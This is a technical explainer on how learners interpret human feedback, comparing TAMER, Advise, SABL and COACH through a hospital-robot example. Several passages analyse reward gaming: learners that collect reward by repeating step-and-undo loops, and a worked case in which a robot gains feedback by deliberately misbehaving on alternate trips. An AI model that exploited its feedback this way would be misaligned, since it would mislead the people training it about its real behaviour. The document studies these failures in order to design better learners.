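Some evidence suggests that the effects of praise outlast it. *Social is special* cites a 2011 study by Cooke and colleagues, in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, they were still eating more of it than other children. However, the paper acknowledges that researchers have rarely used rewards and punishments to test the mental abilities behind value feedback. Most of its evidence comes from studies of imitation and demonstration.

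The 2019 experiments show that it is unsafe to sum people's scores like rewards, but they do not show that the scores are values. The successful learners treated the scores as labels for right and wrong actions. Neither reading includes a baseline that moves with the learner's policy, although Ho and colleagues (2019) discuss a finding that suggests one. In studies by Meyer and others, learners who believed the teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because a teacher praises an easy success only if she expects little of the learner. The right-or-wrong model cannot produce this effect. Ho and colleagues suggest adding the teacher's belief about the learner's competence, which would bring the model closer to policy-dependent feedback.

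### What can be said for the reinforcement view

Ho and colleagues (2019) concede that people may use feedback as both an incentive and a message. When a task involves only one choice, such as whether to press a lever, the incentive and message accounts predict the same feedback. A treat also works as a sign of approval partly because it is pleasant. A teacher could hardly use biscuits to mean "wrong" and shocks to mean "right".

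Experiment 2b is the best evidence for the reinforcement view, since the longest loop had more or less stopped yielding reward after a week of perfect behaviour. A trainer using praise as an incentive would let it fade like this. Ho and colleagues reply that such a trainer would cut the praise quickly, and that shorter loops may have remained. Experiment 3 is harder to explain on the reinforcement view, because teachers kept giving praise even as they watched learners exploit it.

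Real dogs and children may also be less likely to repeat loops for reward than these algorithms, which had no desires apart from feedback. If the effort of each step subtracted more than 0.2 from the learner's reward, the average six-step loop in Experiment 1a would no longer give a net gain, because its total of 1.20 comes to 0.2 per step. A two-step loop on the path could still give one if the teacher rewarded both directions generously. The same way of giving rewards may therefore work as an incentive for a dog that gets tired but fail for a robot that doesn't.

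### With a moving baseline, every policy earns zero

Now take a nurse who scores by advantage and always knows the robot's current policy π. Since V^π(s) is itself the average of the robot's action-values, the average score in any situation is

Σ_a π(a|s) A^π(s, a) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) = 0

For the robot that usually speeds through the ward, the average feedback is 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.05 × 5.2 + 0.05 × 9.2 = 0. The average is also zero for the robot that usually goes round, because frequent small praise balances rare heavy criticism.

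Since the average is zero in every situation the robot can reach, the expected total is zero as well:

E_π[ A^π(s₀, a₀) + γA^π(s₁, a₁) + γ²A^π(s₂, a₂) + … ] = 0

A learner that compares policies by their totals will find them all equally good, including the worst one. The individual scores are still useful, because going round has the highest score whatever the robot's habits are. Only the total is uninformative. (The results for Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising method, come with the comparison of algorithms in a later section.)

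### A frozen baseline ranks policies correctly

Suppose instead that the nurse compares every action with one fixed policy μ, such as the robot's behaviour on its first day. She goes on using μ however much the robot changes. Let J(π) be the expected total of true reward when the robot follows π from the start. By definition, her score for an action is

A^μ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[ V^μ(s′) ] − V^μ(s)

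When a robot that follows π adds up its discounted scores, the R terms give J(π). The V terms cancel in pairs, because each step adds the value of the situation the robot enters and the next step subtracts the same value:

(γV^μ(s₁) − V^μ(s₀)) + (γ²V^μ(s₂) − γV^μ(s₁)) + … = −V^μ(s₀)

Only the value of the starting situation is left, and its average is J(μ). The expected total is therefore

E_π[ A^μ(s₀, a₀) + γA^μ(s₁, a₁) + … ] = J(π) − J(μ)

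This is the performance difference lemma of Kakade and Langford (2002). J(μ) is the same for every π, so the policy with the highest total is also the one with the highest true reward. In the ward, the two baselines give these expected totals per trip:

| What the robot always does | True value | Baseline frozen at first-day behaviour | Baseline that follows the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds through | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
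| Drives slowly | 6 | +5.2 | 0 |
| Goes round | 10 | +9.2 | 0 |

It does not matter how good μ is, and the robot does not need to know what it is. The strict nurse measures against ideal behaviour, and her scores of −10, −4 and 0 still put the policies in the same order. The problem therefore arises because the baseline moves.

The lemma assumes that the scores have the right size as well as the right sign. If the nurse's scale stopped at +5, driving slowly and going round would both score +5 against the first-day baseline, and the robot would have no reason to prefer the route that obeys the norm.

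### The link to potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) reached the same cancellation from a different direction. They asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best policy. The answer was *potential-based shaping*, which adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ is any fixed function that gives a number to each situation. The learner receives the potential of the situation it enters and pays it back when it leaves. A loop therefore gains it nothing beyond what the original reward already pays. The dog owner's scores broke this rule, because the −0.5 for a step back took back only half of the +1 for the step forward. As Bahrpeyma explains, the theorem also has a converse: no other extra reward of this type is safe in every possible environment.

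The frozen-baseline score is, on average, the true reward plus a shaping term with Φ = V^μ, so a teacher who gave such scores would also avoid the loop problem. Shaping subtracts the same constant, Φ(s₀), from every policy's total, so the policies keep their order. If the baseline follows the learner, Φ becomes V^π and each policy has its own value subtracted, so every total is V^π(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 0.

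A potential may change during training under certain conditions. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the best policies stay the same if the learner pays the old potential when it leaves a situation and receives the updated one when it arrives:

F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s)

A nurse who scores a robot by advantage uses her current baseline to value the situations before and after each step, and she may revise that baseline before the next step. The value added when the robot reaches a situation may then differ from the value subtracted when it leaves, so the two may not cancel when the scores are summed. The robot's total loses the difference if her opinion of its behaviour has risen between the steps, and gains it if her opinion has fallen. Bahrpeyma warns against claiming that shaping preserves the best policy of the original task when the potential depends on the learner's current policy.

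### Could a learner profit from a relapse?

If the robot gets more praise later when its baseline is lower, it might benefit from misbehaving occasionally. The following calculation uses an invented nurse and is not an observed result.

Going round the ward is worth 10 and speeding through it is worth 0. The nurse expects the robot to repeat its last trip and scores each new trip by how much better or worse it is than expected. A robot that always goes round therefore scores 10 − 10 = 0 every time. If it speeds through once, it scores 0 − 10 = −10. The nurse then expects speeding, so the robot scores 10 − 0 = +10 when it goes round again. These two scores sum to zero, but if the robot discounts by a factor of 0.9 per trip, the +10 is worth only 9 and the robot loses 1 point overall.

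The result changes if the nurse weighs praise and criticism differently. If she multiplies her praise by p and her criticism by c, a one-trip relapse raises the discounted sum of feedback only when γp is greater than c.

| Nurse | Score for relapse | Discounted score for recovery | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both equally | −10 | +9 | −1 |
| Halves her criticism | −5 | +9 | +4 |
| Doubles her criticism | −20 | +9 | −11 |

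If the nurse halves her criticism, a robot can maximise its total feedback by speeding past the patients on every other trip. A teacher might well score like this out of kindness or to avoid discouraging the learner. She might also overlook small lapses. If she ignored any decline of 4 points or less but praised every improvement, a robot that alternated between driving slowly and going round would collect +4 on every second trip.

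A nurse who changes her expectations slowly does not create this problem by herself. Let b be the value she expects and v the true value of what the robot does. After each trip she moves b a fraction η of the way towards v:

b_next = b + η(v − b)

Each score v − b then equals (b_next − b)/η, so the undiscounted total over many trips is (b_end − b_start)/η. The total is zero whenever her expectation ends where it began, however the robot behaved in between. With η = 0.5, for example, a relapse scores −10, and the trips after it score +5, +2.5, +1.25 and so on, which add up to 10 and cancel the −10.

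It is unknown whether a learner could increase its total feedback from human teachers by relapsing and then recovering. In the virtual-dog experiment, people praised improvement about as strongly as they criticised decline, but no dog relapsed and then recovered. Experiment 2b came closer, as the dog got worse again on day 13 after a week of perfect behaviour. However, the experiment ended before the dog could recover, and the tests of feedback that Ho and colleagues (2019) report stop at day 12.

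## Learners that expect a fixed score or label, and how they unlearn

A learner can avoid both the loops and the zero totals by never adding up scores. TAMER, Advise and SABL, three methods published between 2008 and 2014, work this way. Each uses the teacher's feedback to work out which action she prefers in a given situation, then takes that action. But all three assume that feedback does not depend on the learner's current policy, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out. If it does, the learner may keep using scores that were accurate when the teacher gave them but have since become misleading.

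### TAMER: predict the score, pick the highest

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, treat learning from a teacher as a prediction problem. The learner keeps an estimate H(s, a) of the score that the teacher would give each action in each situation. When a new score arrives, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[ score − H(s, a) ]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. At the next decision, the learner predicts a score for every available action and takes the one with the highest prediction. This version keeps a separate estimate for each action, whereas the original predicts scores from a weighted sum of features and adjusts the weights.

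TAMER optimizes only for the next score (a discount factor of 0, according to UT Austin's project page). Knox and Stone assume that the score already reflects an action's long-term effects.

TAMER does not treat a score of zero as feedback and leaves its estimate unchanged, because the teacher may be letting the learner carry on.

With human trainers, TAMER cleared an average of about 66 lines in its third game of Tetris. None of the self-taught programs that Knox and Stone used for comparison cleared more than 5 lines by that stage, though the best cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

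### A stale label in the ward

A *stale label* is feedback that a teacher gave to an earlier policy and that the learner still uses after its policy has changed. Such a label can bring back a bad habit, as in the example of the hospital robot.

Suppose the robot keeps a TAMER-style entry for each of its three routes. Once it has learned from the scores, it takes the route with the highest entry on 90% of trips and each of the others on 5%, whereas the original TAMER always takes the highest. While the robot still has its habit of speeding, the nurse's scores bring the entries to −0.8 for speeding, +5.2 for driving slowly and +9.2 for going round. The robot therefore starts going round, as it should.

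The nurse soon gets used to this. Her baseline rises from 0.8 to 9.3, and her score for going round falls from +9.2 to +0.7. Each new score now pulls the entry for going round down, while the entry for driving slowly stays where it was. With α = 0.1, seven trips are enough to reverse the order:

| | Entry for driving slowly | Entry for going round |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from when the robot usually sped | +5.2 | +9.2 |
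| After seven new scores for going round only | +5.2 | +4.8 |
| After seven new scores for each route | +0.8 | +4.8 |

In the second row the robot goes back to driving slowly past the patients, even though the nurse made no mistake and gave only positive scores for going round.

The last row shows that the entries stay in the same order if the nurse rescores both routes equally often. Her new baseline lowers both scores by 8.5, so equal numbers of new scores leave the gap of 4 between the entries unchanged. But a robot that goes round on 90% of trips and drives slowly on 5% gets 18 scores for going round for every score for driving slowly. To get equal numbers of scores, it would have to drive past the sleeping patients as often as it went round them.

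A larger step size makes the robot relapse sooner. If it keeps only the latest score for each route, the entry for going round falls to +0.7 after a single trip, and the robot drives slowly on the next one. But it also recovers sooner, because that slow trip brings the entry for driving slowly down to +0.1 or lower.

The slower learner relapses repeatedly because the two entries alternate as the highest while both fall. It settles on going round only when the entry for driving slowly has dropped below +0.7. Not counting occasional trials of other routes, this takes 21 slow drives if the nurse adjusts her baseline immediately to every switch, and eight if she still expects the robot to go round and scores each slow drive −3.3.

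The nurse's faint praise for routine trips makes the robot relapse. She would do less harm by not scoring those trips at all. TAMER doesn't update when it gets no score, so the entry for going round would stay at +9.2 and the robot would keep going round.

### A robot that moved after a reward for staying

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of failure on a real robot. They wanted a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to stay still whenever a pink ball was in view and to drive forward when only a cylinder was in view.

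They first showed the robot the ball alone and pressed a button many times in quick succession to reward it for staying still, which added up to a large score. Next they showed it the cylinder alone and trained it to drive forward. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it for this with a single press, and it moved forward.

Their explanation is that TAMER treated the single press as a new, lower target for staying, which pulled its prediction for staying below the one for moving forward. With invented numbers, the robot might have predicted 10 for staying and 5 for moving forward. A reward of 1 would then be evidence that 10 was too high, and a large enough correction would lower the prediction below 5.

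This is direct evidence that praise can make TAMER abandon the action that earned it, but weaker evidence about ordinary teaching. MacGlashan and colleagues designed the scenario to bring out the problem, and the trainer in their robot study was a co-author. They write that TAMER unlearned consistently, but do not say how many times they ran the test.

The test shows that TAMER is vulnerable to shrinking praise, whatever the reason. Even a teacher whose baseline never moved could cause the same relapse by pressing the button many times on Monday and only once on Tuesday. The virtual-dog experiment and the fading praise in Ho and colleagues' experiments make it plausible that people praise a learner less as it improves, but none of these experiments involved TAMER.

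In a less staged part of the same study, the co-author trained the robot in five behaviours. TAMER tended to forget earlier lessons after learning new ones, so the co-author had to repeat the earlier feedback.

### Knox and Stone expected a moving target

Knox and Stone, who designed TAMER, were aware of this problem. They cite earlier research which found that people do not have a consistent reward function, and note that animal trainers reward successive approximations of the behaviour they want, raising their standards as the animal improves. They call human reward functions "moving targets" and conclude that a learner needs a prediction method that updates with every score and gives recent scores more weight.

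Recent scores should get more weight, but this only helps with actions the learner is still taking. In the ward, recent scores pulled down the entry for going round, but driving slowly had no recent scores.

Shared features may help more. In Tetris, TAMER describes each move by how it changes the board, so a score for one move also changes its predictions for similar moves. If the teacher becomes stricter, lower scores for recent moves may therefore also lower the predictions for similar moves that the learner has not tried lately. But sharing can also disrupt earlier learning. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute the TurtleBot's forgetting to new feedback in similar contexts, which changed the targets for what the robot had already learned.

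One can defend TAMER more strongly by supposing that the learner could keep every entry equal to the current advantage. Going round has the highest advantage whatever the robot's habits are, so such a robot would switch to it permanently. More generally, MacGlashan and colleagues note that a learner that takes the highest-advantage action in every situation is guaranteed to improve on its current policy, unless that policy is already optimal. This is the improvement step of *policy iteration*, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

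TAMER could handle a changing target if all the target's entries changed together. It makes mistakes when it compares scores from different periods as if the teacher had given them all at the same time.

### Is the action with the highest advantage always optimal?

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, argue that if TAMER could perfectly track the advantage function as it changes, choosing the action with the highest prediction should be optimal, because the action with the highest advantage is always optimal in that situation.

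An action's advantage depends on what the learner would do next, so a good action can look bad if the learner would currently not follow it up well.

Suppose the hospital robot chooses between two errands. A trip to the laboratory is worth 5. A trip to the pharmacy earns nothing at first but takes the robot to the ward, where speeding is worth 0 and going round is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the errands compare as follows:

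| What the robot always does at the ward | Value of laboratory errand | Value of pharmacy errand | Errand with the highest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds through | 5 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | Laboratory |
| Goes round | 5 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Pharmacy |

The best policy, worth 9, is to go to the pharmacy and take the route round the ward. But a robot that always speeds will get its highest score for choosing the laboratory. Choosing the laboratory improves on the robot's current behaviour, which is all the theorem guarantees, but it isn't optimal.

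The claim holds if the learner already behaves optimally after the current choice. This is why it holds at the ward, where only one decision is in question. It also holds for the strict nurse, who compares the robot with ideal behaviour, but her feedback does not depend on the robot's policy.

Much of the argument still holds if the scoring is repeated. If the robot takes the highest-scoring action in every situation, it will choose the laboratory and, at the ward, switch to going round. In the next round of scores, the pharmacy has the higher advantage, so the robot chooses it and reaches the best policy. This procedure, called policy iteration, reaches the best policy after finitely many rounds in any task with finitely many situations and actions.

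With a human teacher, the second round may never happen. A robot that now always goes to the laboratory never passes the ward, so the nurse cannot see that it would go around it. She will probably keep scoring the pharmacy errand as if the robot still sped. The guarantee requires a teacher who knows the robot's whole policy, including what it would do in places it no longer visits.

Shah and colleagues say that nobody knows exactly how TAMER responds to advantage feedback. It had difficulty with such feedback in their simulated grid world, though they mention simulated results by others in which it did well.

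### Advise: counting right and wrong labels

Shrinking praise does no harm if the learner ignores its size. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced Advise, which treats each piece of feedback as a label that says whether the action was right or wrong. For each action in each situation it calculates Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is optimal is then

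P(optimal) = C^Δ / [ C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ ]

The consistency parameter C is the probability that a label matches what the teacher considers optimal. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so every action keeps a 0.5 probability of being optimal. At C = 0.8, an action with three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones has a probability of 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 98%.

This formula looks at each action separately. Griffith and colleagues then assume that the teacher has only one optimal action in mind, so that evidence for one action counts against the others:

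P(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all other actions)

The ratio of two actions' probabilities is C/(1 − C) raised to the power of the difference in their Δ. With C = 0.8, each additional label by which one action leads the other multiplies this ratio by 4. Advise then multiplies these probabilities by those of an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy, which learns from the environment's rewards at the same time.

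Advise would have handled the TurtleBot's single press easily, counting it as one more "right" label for staying and so making staying more likely. It has trouble when a moving baseline changes the sign of the feedback.

Suppose the nurse labels an action "right" if its advantage is positive and "wrong" if it is negative. In its first weeks the robot usually speeds, so driving slowly and going round are both improvements. It happens to drive slowly 12 times and go round twice, and gets a "right" label each time. Driving slowly is now ahead by 10 labels, and Advise calculates the odds in its favour as 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Unless the environment's rewards strongly favour going round, the robot will drive slowly on almost every trip.

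The nurse could still correct the robot by labeling slow driving "wrong" ten times, after which Advise would rate the two routes equally. But driving slowly is now the robot's habit, so its advantage is close to zero, and a nurse who judges by improvement has almost no reason to comment. Advise does not learn from silence, so the robot may keep breaking the norm indefinitely.

A different history can lead to the right answer. Suppose the robot had learned to go round before it had many labels for driving slowly, and the nurse then criticised it whenever it went back to driving slowly. It might end up with 20 "right" labels for going round, 20 "wrong" ones for speeding, and 12 of each for driving slowly. Advise would then choose to go round with near certainty, even though it treated the 24 labels for driving slowly as no evidence. It uses only the difference between the counts, so it cannot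 distinguish a label that changed once from one that kept changing at random.

Estimating the nurse's consistency would not remove this confusion. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to several teachers and estimates a separate C for each one during training. In the second history, 52 of the nurse's 64 labels agree with the norm, so an estimate based on these counts would be about 0.81, as if she made a mistake on roughly one label in five. But all 12 apparent mistakes concern the same action and come from the same early period.

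The extension also has the learner request feedback on the actions it is most uncertain about. This saves effort when the labels are merely noisy, but a dozen unanimous early labels would make the learner confident, so the robot in the first history would have little reason to ask again about driving slowly.

No test of Advise has yet shown any of this. Griffith and colleagues tested it on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher that worked from a list of optimal actions and made random mistakes. Advise was robust to sparse and inconsistent labels, but the inconsistency never depended on what the learner usually did. Erskine and colleagues also simulated their teachers. Zhang and colleagues mention a later validation with human trainers, which makes Advise more credible as a practical method but leaves open how it handles labels that change sign. Griffith and colleagues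 warn that a fixed C may not be enough for real people.

### SABL: learning from silence

Advise does not use the teacher's silence as evidence. Some teachers praise correct actions and say nothing about mistakes, while others criticise mistakes and say nothing about correct actions. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) presents SABL, a method that infers which policy the teacher is trying to teach and uses a model of her teaching strategy to interpret her silence.

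Like Advise, SABL treats feedback as uncertain evidence about right and wrong actions. It adds parameters for how often the teacher gives explicit praise or criticism, and can learn these parameters from her feedback. By Bayes' rule, the evidence in a silent response is

P(silence | action is right) / P(silence | action is wrong)

If the nurse stays silent after 20% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones, silence is four times as likely after a wrong action, so it is mild criticism. If the percentages are reversed, it is mild approval. Teachers do differ in this respect. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) shows that people give feedback in many different ways. Zhang and colleagues add that a trainer's strategy can depend on her experience with pets and on how the learner responds.

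When the explicit labels change sign, SABL has the same problem as Advise, because it infers a single target policy from all the feedback. Early praise for driving slowly is evidence that the target policy includes driving slowly, and later criticism has to outweigh that evidence.

Silence can also cause a learner to unlearn good behaviour. Suppose the nurse begins by praising good trips and ignoring bad ones, so SABL learns to treat her silence as criticism at odds of 4 to 1. Once the robot reliably goes round, she is content and stops commenting. Five silent trips in a row then count against going round by a factor of 4⁵, or about 1,000. If the model allows for occasional mistakes, her silence will eventually outweigh all the earlier praise, and the robot will give up the right route.

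Treating silence as approval solves that problem but creates another. A nurse who judges by improvement also stays silent once a robot has settled into driving slowly, and the robot would take this as approval when it means only that the robot did what it usually does. To interpret her silence correctly, SABL would need to know how often the robot had recently acted that way, which its model of the teacher leaves out.

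The tests of SABL are more favourable, though they do not address this problem. In user studies by Loftin et al., SABL and a companion algorithm learned faster than methods that treat feedback as numbers. The task was a *contextual bandit*, in which choices have no effect on later situations. Results with simulated trainers were similar, both on that task and on tasks that involved sequences of decisions. Ho and colleagues' experiments with human teachers also favoured learners that treated praise as evidence. Right-or-wrong labels therefore seem to be a workable approximation for short tasks with one clear target. Nobody seems to have tested whether this still holds after a learner has spent weeks doing something that was once an improvement.

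Instructions could reduce the ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them that the learner would take it as positive, or as negative. A nurse who knew that the robot took silence as approval might keep criticising slow drives after they had become routine. She would then be judging the robot by the norm, at least when deciding whether to speak.

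## Using feedback directly to change the policy: COACH and its variants

TAMER, Advise and SABL go wrong because they keep old evidence and weigh it against new scores after the teacher's baseline has changed. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues proposed together with the virtual-dog experiment, uses each score once, to make the action a little more or less likely, and then discards it. A score relative to the learner's current policy works well for this because it only has to be right when the teacher gives it.

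### From the policy gradient to COACH

The learner's policy has adjustable parameters θ, and small changes in θ make small changes in its probabilities. As before, J(π) is the expected total of true reward, which the teacher has in mind and the learner never sees. The learner improves fastest by moving θ along the gradient ∇J. The *policy gradient theorem* of Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gives this direction:

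∇J = Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q^π(s, a)

Here d^π(s) measures how often the learner visits situation s, and a visit at step t counts γ^t.

The learner cannot try every action on each visit. It takes one action with probability π(a|s), so its experience contains more common actions than rare ones. Dividing by π(a|s) corrects for this, and ∇π/π is the same as ∇log π. The result is COACH's update, where f is the score and α the step size:

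θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

On average, this update climbs J if the average score for each action is

E[f] = Q^π(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any number that does not depend on the action. It drops out because the probabilities always sum to 1:

Σ_a ∇π(a|s) v(s) = v(s) ∇Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s) ∇1 = 0

A teacher can therefore give either long-run values under the current policy (v = 0) or advantages (v = V^π), and COACH will perform gradient ascent on the same objective. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has a critic that uses rewards to estimate how much better or worse each step went than expected. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the human in COACH as replacing this critic.

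### One update at the ward

Suppose the hospital robot has a preference θ_a for each of its three routes and chooses a route with probability proportional to exp(θ_a), a rule called *softmax*. A score f for route a then changes the preference for any route b by

α f (1 − π(b)) if b is the route taken, and −α f π(b) if it is not

Averaged over the routes the robot might take, the change in each preference is α π(b) A^π(b). Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the same expression with an extra factor for how often the learner visits the situation. With α = 1, the nurse's advantage scores produce these average changes:

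| Usual behaviour | Speeding | Driving slowly | Going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds through | −0.720 | +0.260 | +0.460 |
| Drives slowly | −0.295 | +0.090 | +0.205 |
| Goes round | −0.465 | −0.165 | +0.630 |

After one average update, the robot that used to speed on 90% of trips speeds on 75%, goes round on 14% and drives slowly on 11%. It goes round on 54% of trips after two updates and 93% after three. Its preference for driving slowly rises in the first two updates and falls in the third, when the robot's value at the ward has passed 6. A robot that starts with the habit of driving slowly needs seven updates to go round on 93% of trips, because it rarely tries that better route and its usual route earns almost no criticism.

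This is consistent with the earlier result that every policy earns a total of zero from a nurse who scores by advantage, because COACH does not compare those totals. Each update holds the nurse's current baseline fixed and makes a small change to the policy that would score better against it. By the performance difference lemma, a fixed baseline ranks policies correctly, so the change is an improvement. The nurse then adopts a new baseline, which the next update uses.

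Bahrpeyma extends this reading beyond human teachers to any signal that measures a learner against its own current competence, including many rewards that programs generate for themselves. Such a signal is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

### Silence and the three training strategies

COACH multiplies each policy change by the feedback score, so a score of zero has no effect. If a nurse stops commenting once the robot reliably goes round, her silence counts as zero and the policy stays the same, whereas SABL could treat her silence as criticism.

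Small scores are equally safe, because even faint praise makes an action slightly more likely. MacGlashan and colleagues note that COACH so avoids the unlearning that small scores caused in TAMER on the TurtleBot. The drawback is that silence cannot correct the policy. If the robot has settled into driving slowly and the nurse has stopped reacting, the robot will keep breaching the norm.

In an earlier preprint, MacGlashan and colleagues argue that advantage feedback matches three strategies that professional animal and behaviour trainers use.

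With *diminishing returns*, the trainer praises a good action less as it becomes habitual. The advantage, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), also shrinks to zero, because V^π(s) approaches Q^π(s, a) as π(a|s) approaches 1. Diminishing feedback saves the trainer effort and removes the need to announce when training is over.

*Differential feedback* gives larger scores to larger improvements, as the advantage does by definition. The robot uses the sizes of the scores to learn which changes matter more.

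The trainer can also reward an intermediate behavior and punish it later, as the nurse does with slow driving. The preprint calls this strategy "policy shaping" (unrelated to the Griffith paper of that name). This way, the learner always has a way to improve, even when there are too many possible policies to search.

These strategies are a reason to want a learner like COACH, but this does not mean that untrained people use all three. The scores in the virtual-dog experiment only partly matched the advantage.

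### What the teacher has to judge correctly

The nurse can only estimate the robot's policy, and her estimate may be out of date. How much this matters depends on what she gets wrong.

Suppose the robot now goes round on 90% of trips, but the nurse still compares it with its first-day behaviour, so she scores speeding −0.8, driving slowly +5.2 and going round +9.2. She praises slow driving, which she ought to criticise. Yet her baseline is a single number subtracted from every action, so it belongs to v(s) and drops out. The table shows how 20 typical trips change the preference for driving slowly, if α is too small for the policy to shift much in between (the changes are before multiplication by α):

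| Nurse's baseline | 18 trips going round | 1 slow trip | 1 speeding trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date (9.3) | −0.63 | −3.14 | +0.47 | −3.30 |
| First-day (0.8) | −8.28 | +4.94 | +0.04 | −3.30 |

With the old baseline, the slow trip strengthens slow driving, but the warm praise for going round weakens it more. Sutton and colleagues point out that the choice of v(s) can still greatly affect how much the updates vary from one trip to the next.

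The balance depends on the nurse also scoring routine trips. If she keeps her old baseline but stops praising the robot for going round, the −8.28 disappears and the preference for slow driving rises by 4.98. If her baseline is up to date, the same silence makes a difference of only 0.63, and the preference for slow driving still falls. A lagging baseline is therefore harmless on average only when feedback is complete, but people tend to give less feedback as training goes on.

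A nurse with an outdated view of what the robot will do *later* causes a more serious problem. In the earlier example of two errands, the laboratory is worth 5, and the pharmacy is worth 9 if the robot goes round the ward but 0 if it speeds through. The robot has learned to go round and chooses each errand half the time, but the nurse assumes that it still speeds through.

| Nurse's view of the robot at the ward | Score for laboratory | Score for pharmacy |
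|---|---|---|
| Goes round (correct) | 5 − 7 = −2 | 9 − 7 = +2 |
| Speeds through (outdated) | 5 − 2.5 = +2.5 | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 |

Her mistake changes the value of one errand but not the other, so no single v(s) can account for it. COACH will steer the robot away from the better errand, and more scores of the same kind will push it further in that direction. The teacher must get the relative value of the actions in each situation right, not their absolute value, as Sutton and colleagues say of a learned critic.

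### Real-time COACH

On a real robot, people react late and cannot score every action. *Real-time COACH* adds three devices to deal with this.

The trainer presses buttons with fixed values, and the algorithm adds up presses made in quick succession, so she can give a strong score by pressing several times. People usually take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the algorithm applies each score to what the robot was doing d steps earlier, where d is a fixed number.

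It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading memory of recent actions that lets one score affect several of them:

e ← λe + ∇log π(a_{t−d} | s_{t−d})

θ ← θ + α f e

The decay rate λ sets how far back each score assigns credit, from a single action when λ = 0 to a long sequence when λ is near 1. If the scores are exact advantages, the trace only adds noise, because later scores average zero whatever the robot did earlier. The trace helps when feedback is late or rare, or when the trainer wants to reward a whole sequence.

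MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot that chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. The trainer held a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The +1 and −1 buttons used a trace with λ = 0.95, whose weight halves in about 0.45 seconds. The +4 button used λ = 0.9999, whose weight takes nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reward almost everything the robot had done in a short session.

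The robot learned five behaviours:

- approach a pink ball when far from it and back away when near
- back away from the ball when near and turn away when far
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- drive to the cylinder.

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the time to check that it worked. For the last one, the robot already followed the ball, so the trainer used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and then pressed +4. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

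TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, which the trainer built up from parts. Its failure with the lure is only weak evidence about policy-dependent feedback, because MacGlashan and colleagues attribute it to TAMER's inability to reward a long history of actions.

The study shows that COACH can work with camera images and a fast robot, but it did not test whether ordinary people can train COACH. The only trainer was a co-author, who deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback, the strategies that suit COACH best. The results are qualitative, with no success rates or repeated trials.

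The robot also used a variant of the update that changes action preferences directly. In its simplest form, this variant adds αf to the preference for the action taken and leaves the others unchanged. The standard update scales the change by 1 − π(a|s), so if a robot drives slowly 99% of the time, a score of −3.3 for driving slowly lowers that preference by only 0.033α. The variant lowers it by the full 3.3α, and MacGlashan and colleagues chose it because it lets trainers convey their wishes faster.

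But the variant no longer protects against a wrong baseline. Suppose the robot usually drives slowly, and the nurse wrongly thinks it goes round. She then scores slow driving −3.3 and speeding −9.3. In 20 trips, 18 slow drives lower the preference for slow driving by 59.4α, while one speeding trip lowers the preference for speeding by only 9.3α. The robot becomes more likely to speed past the beds, because its most common action receives the most total criticism.

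### A simulated comparison with three kinds of teacher

The conference version of the paper also compares COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, which learns long-run values by adding up rewards. The learner crossed a grid of eight by five squares to a goal worth +5, while avoiding a row of squares that cost 1 each. A simulated teacher gave one of three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the teacher scored | COACH | TAMER | Q-learning |
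|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Only the goal and the forbidden squares | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 | Could fail to learn | Best |
| Action | Also +1 for each correct step | Good | Slightly better than COACH | Failed |
| Improvement | Advantage under the learner's current policy | Best | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Poor for most of training, and 14% of runs still failed at the end |

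MacGlashan and colleagues ran each combination 99 times, with 100 episodes in the improvement test. They cut off any episode that reached 1,000 steps.

Q-learning failed with action feedback because it found a positive reward cycle, in which the learner keeps taking a correct step and then undoing it. With a discount factor of 0.99, this cycle earns about 50 points, while the shortest clean route takes nine steps and earns at most about 13, including the bonus for the goal. COACH avoided the cycle because, with λ = 0, it never credits an action with later scores.

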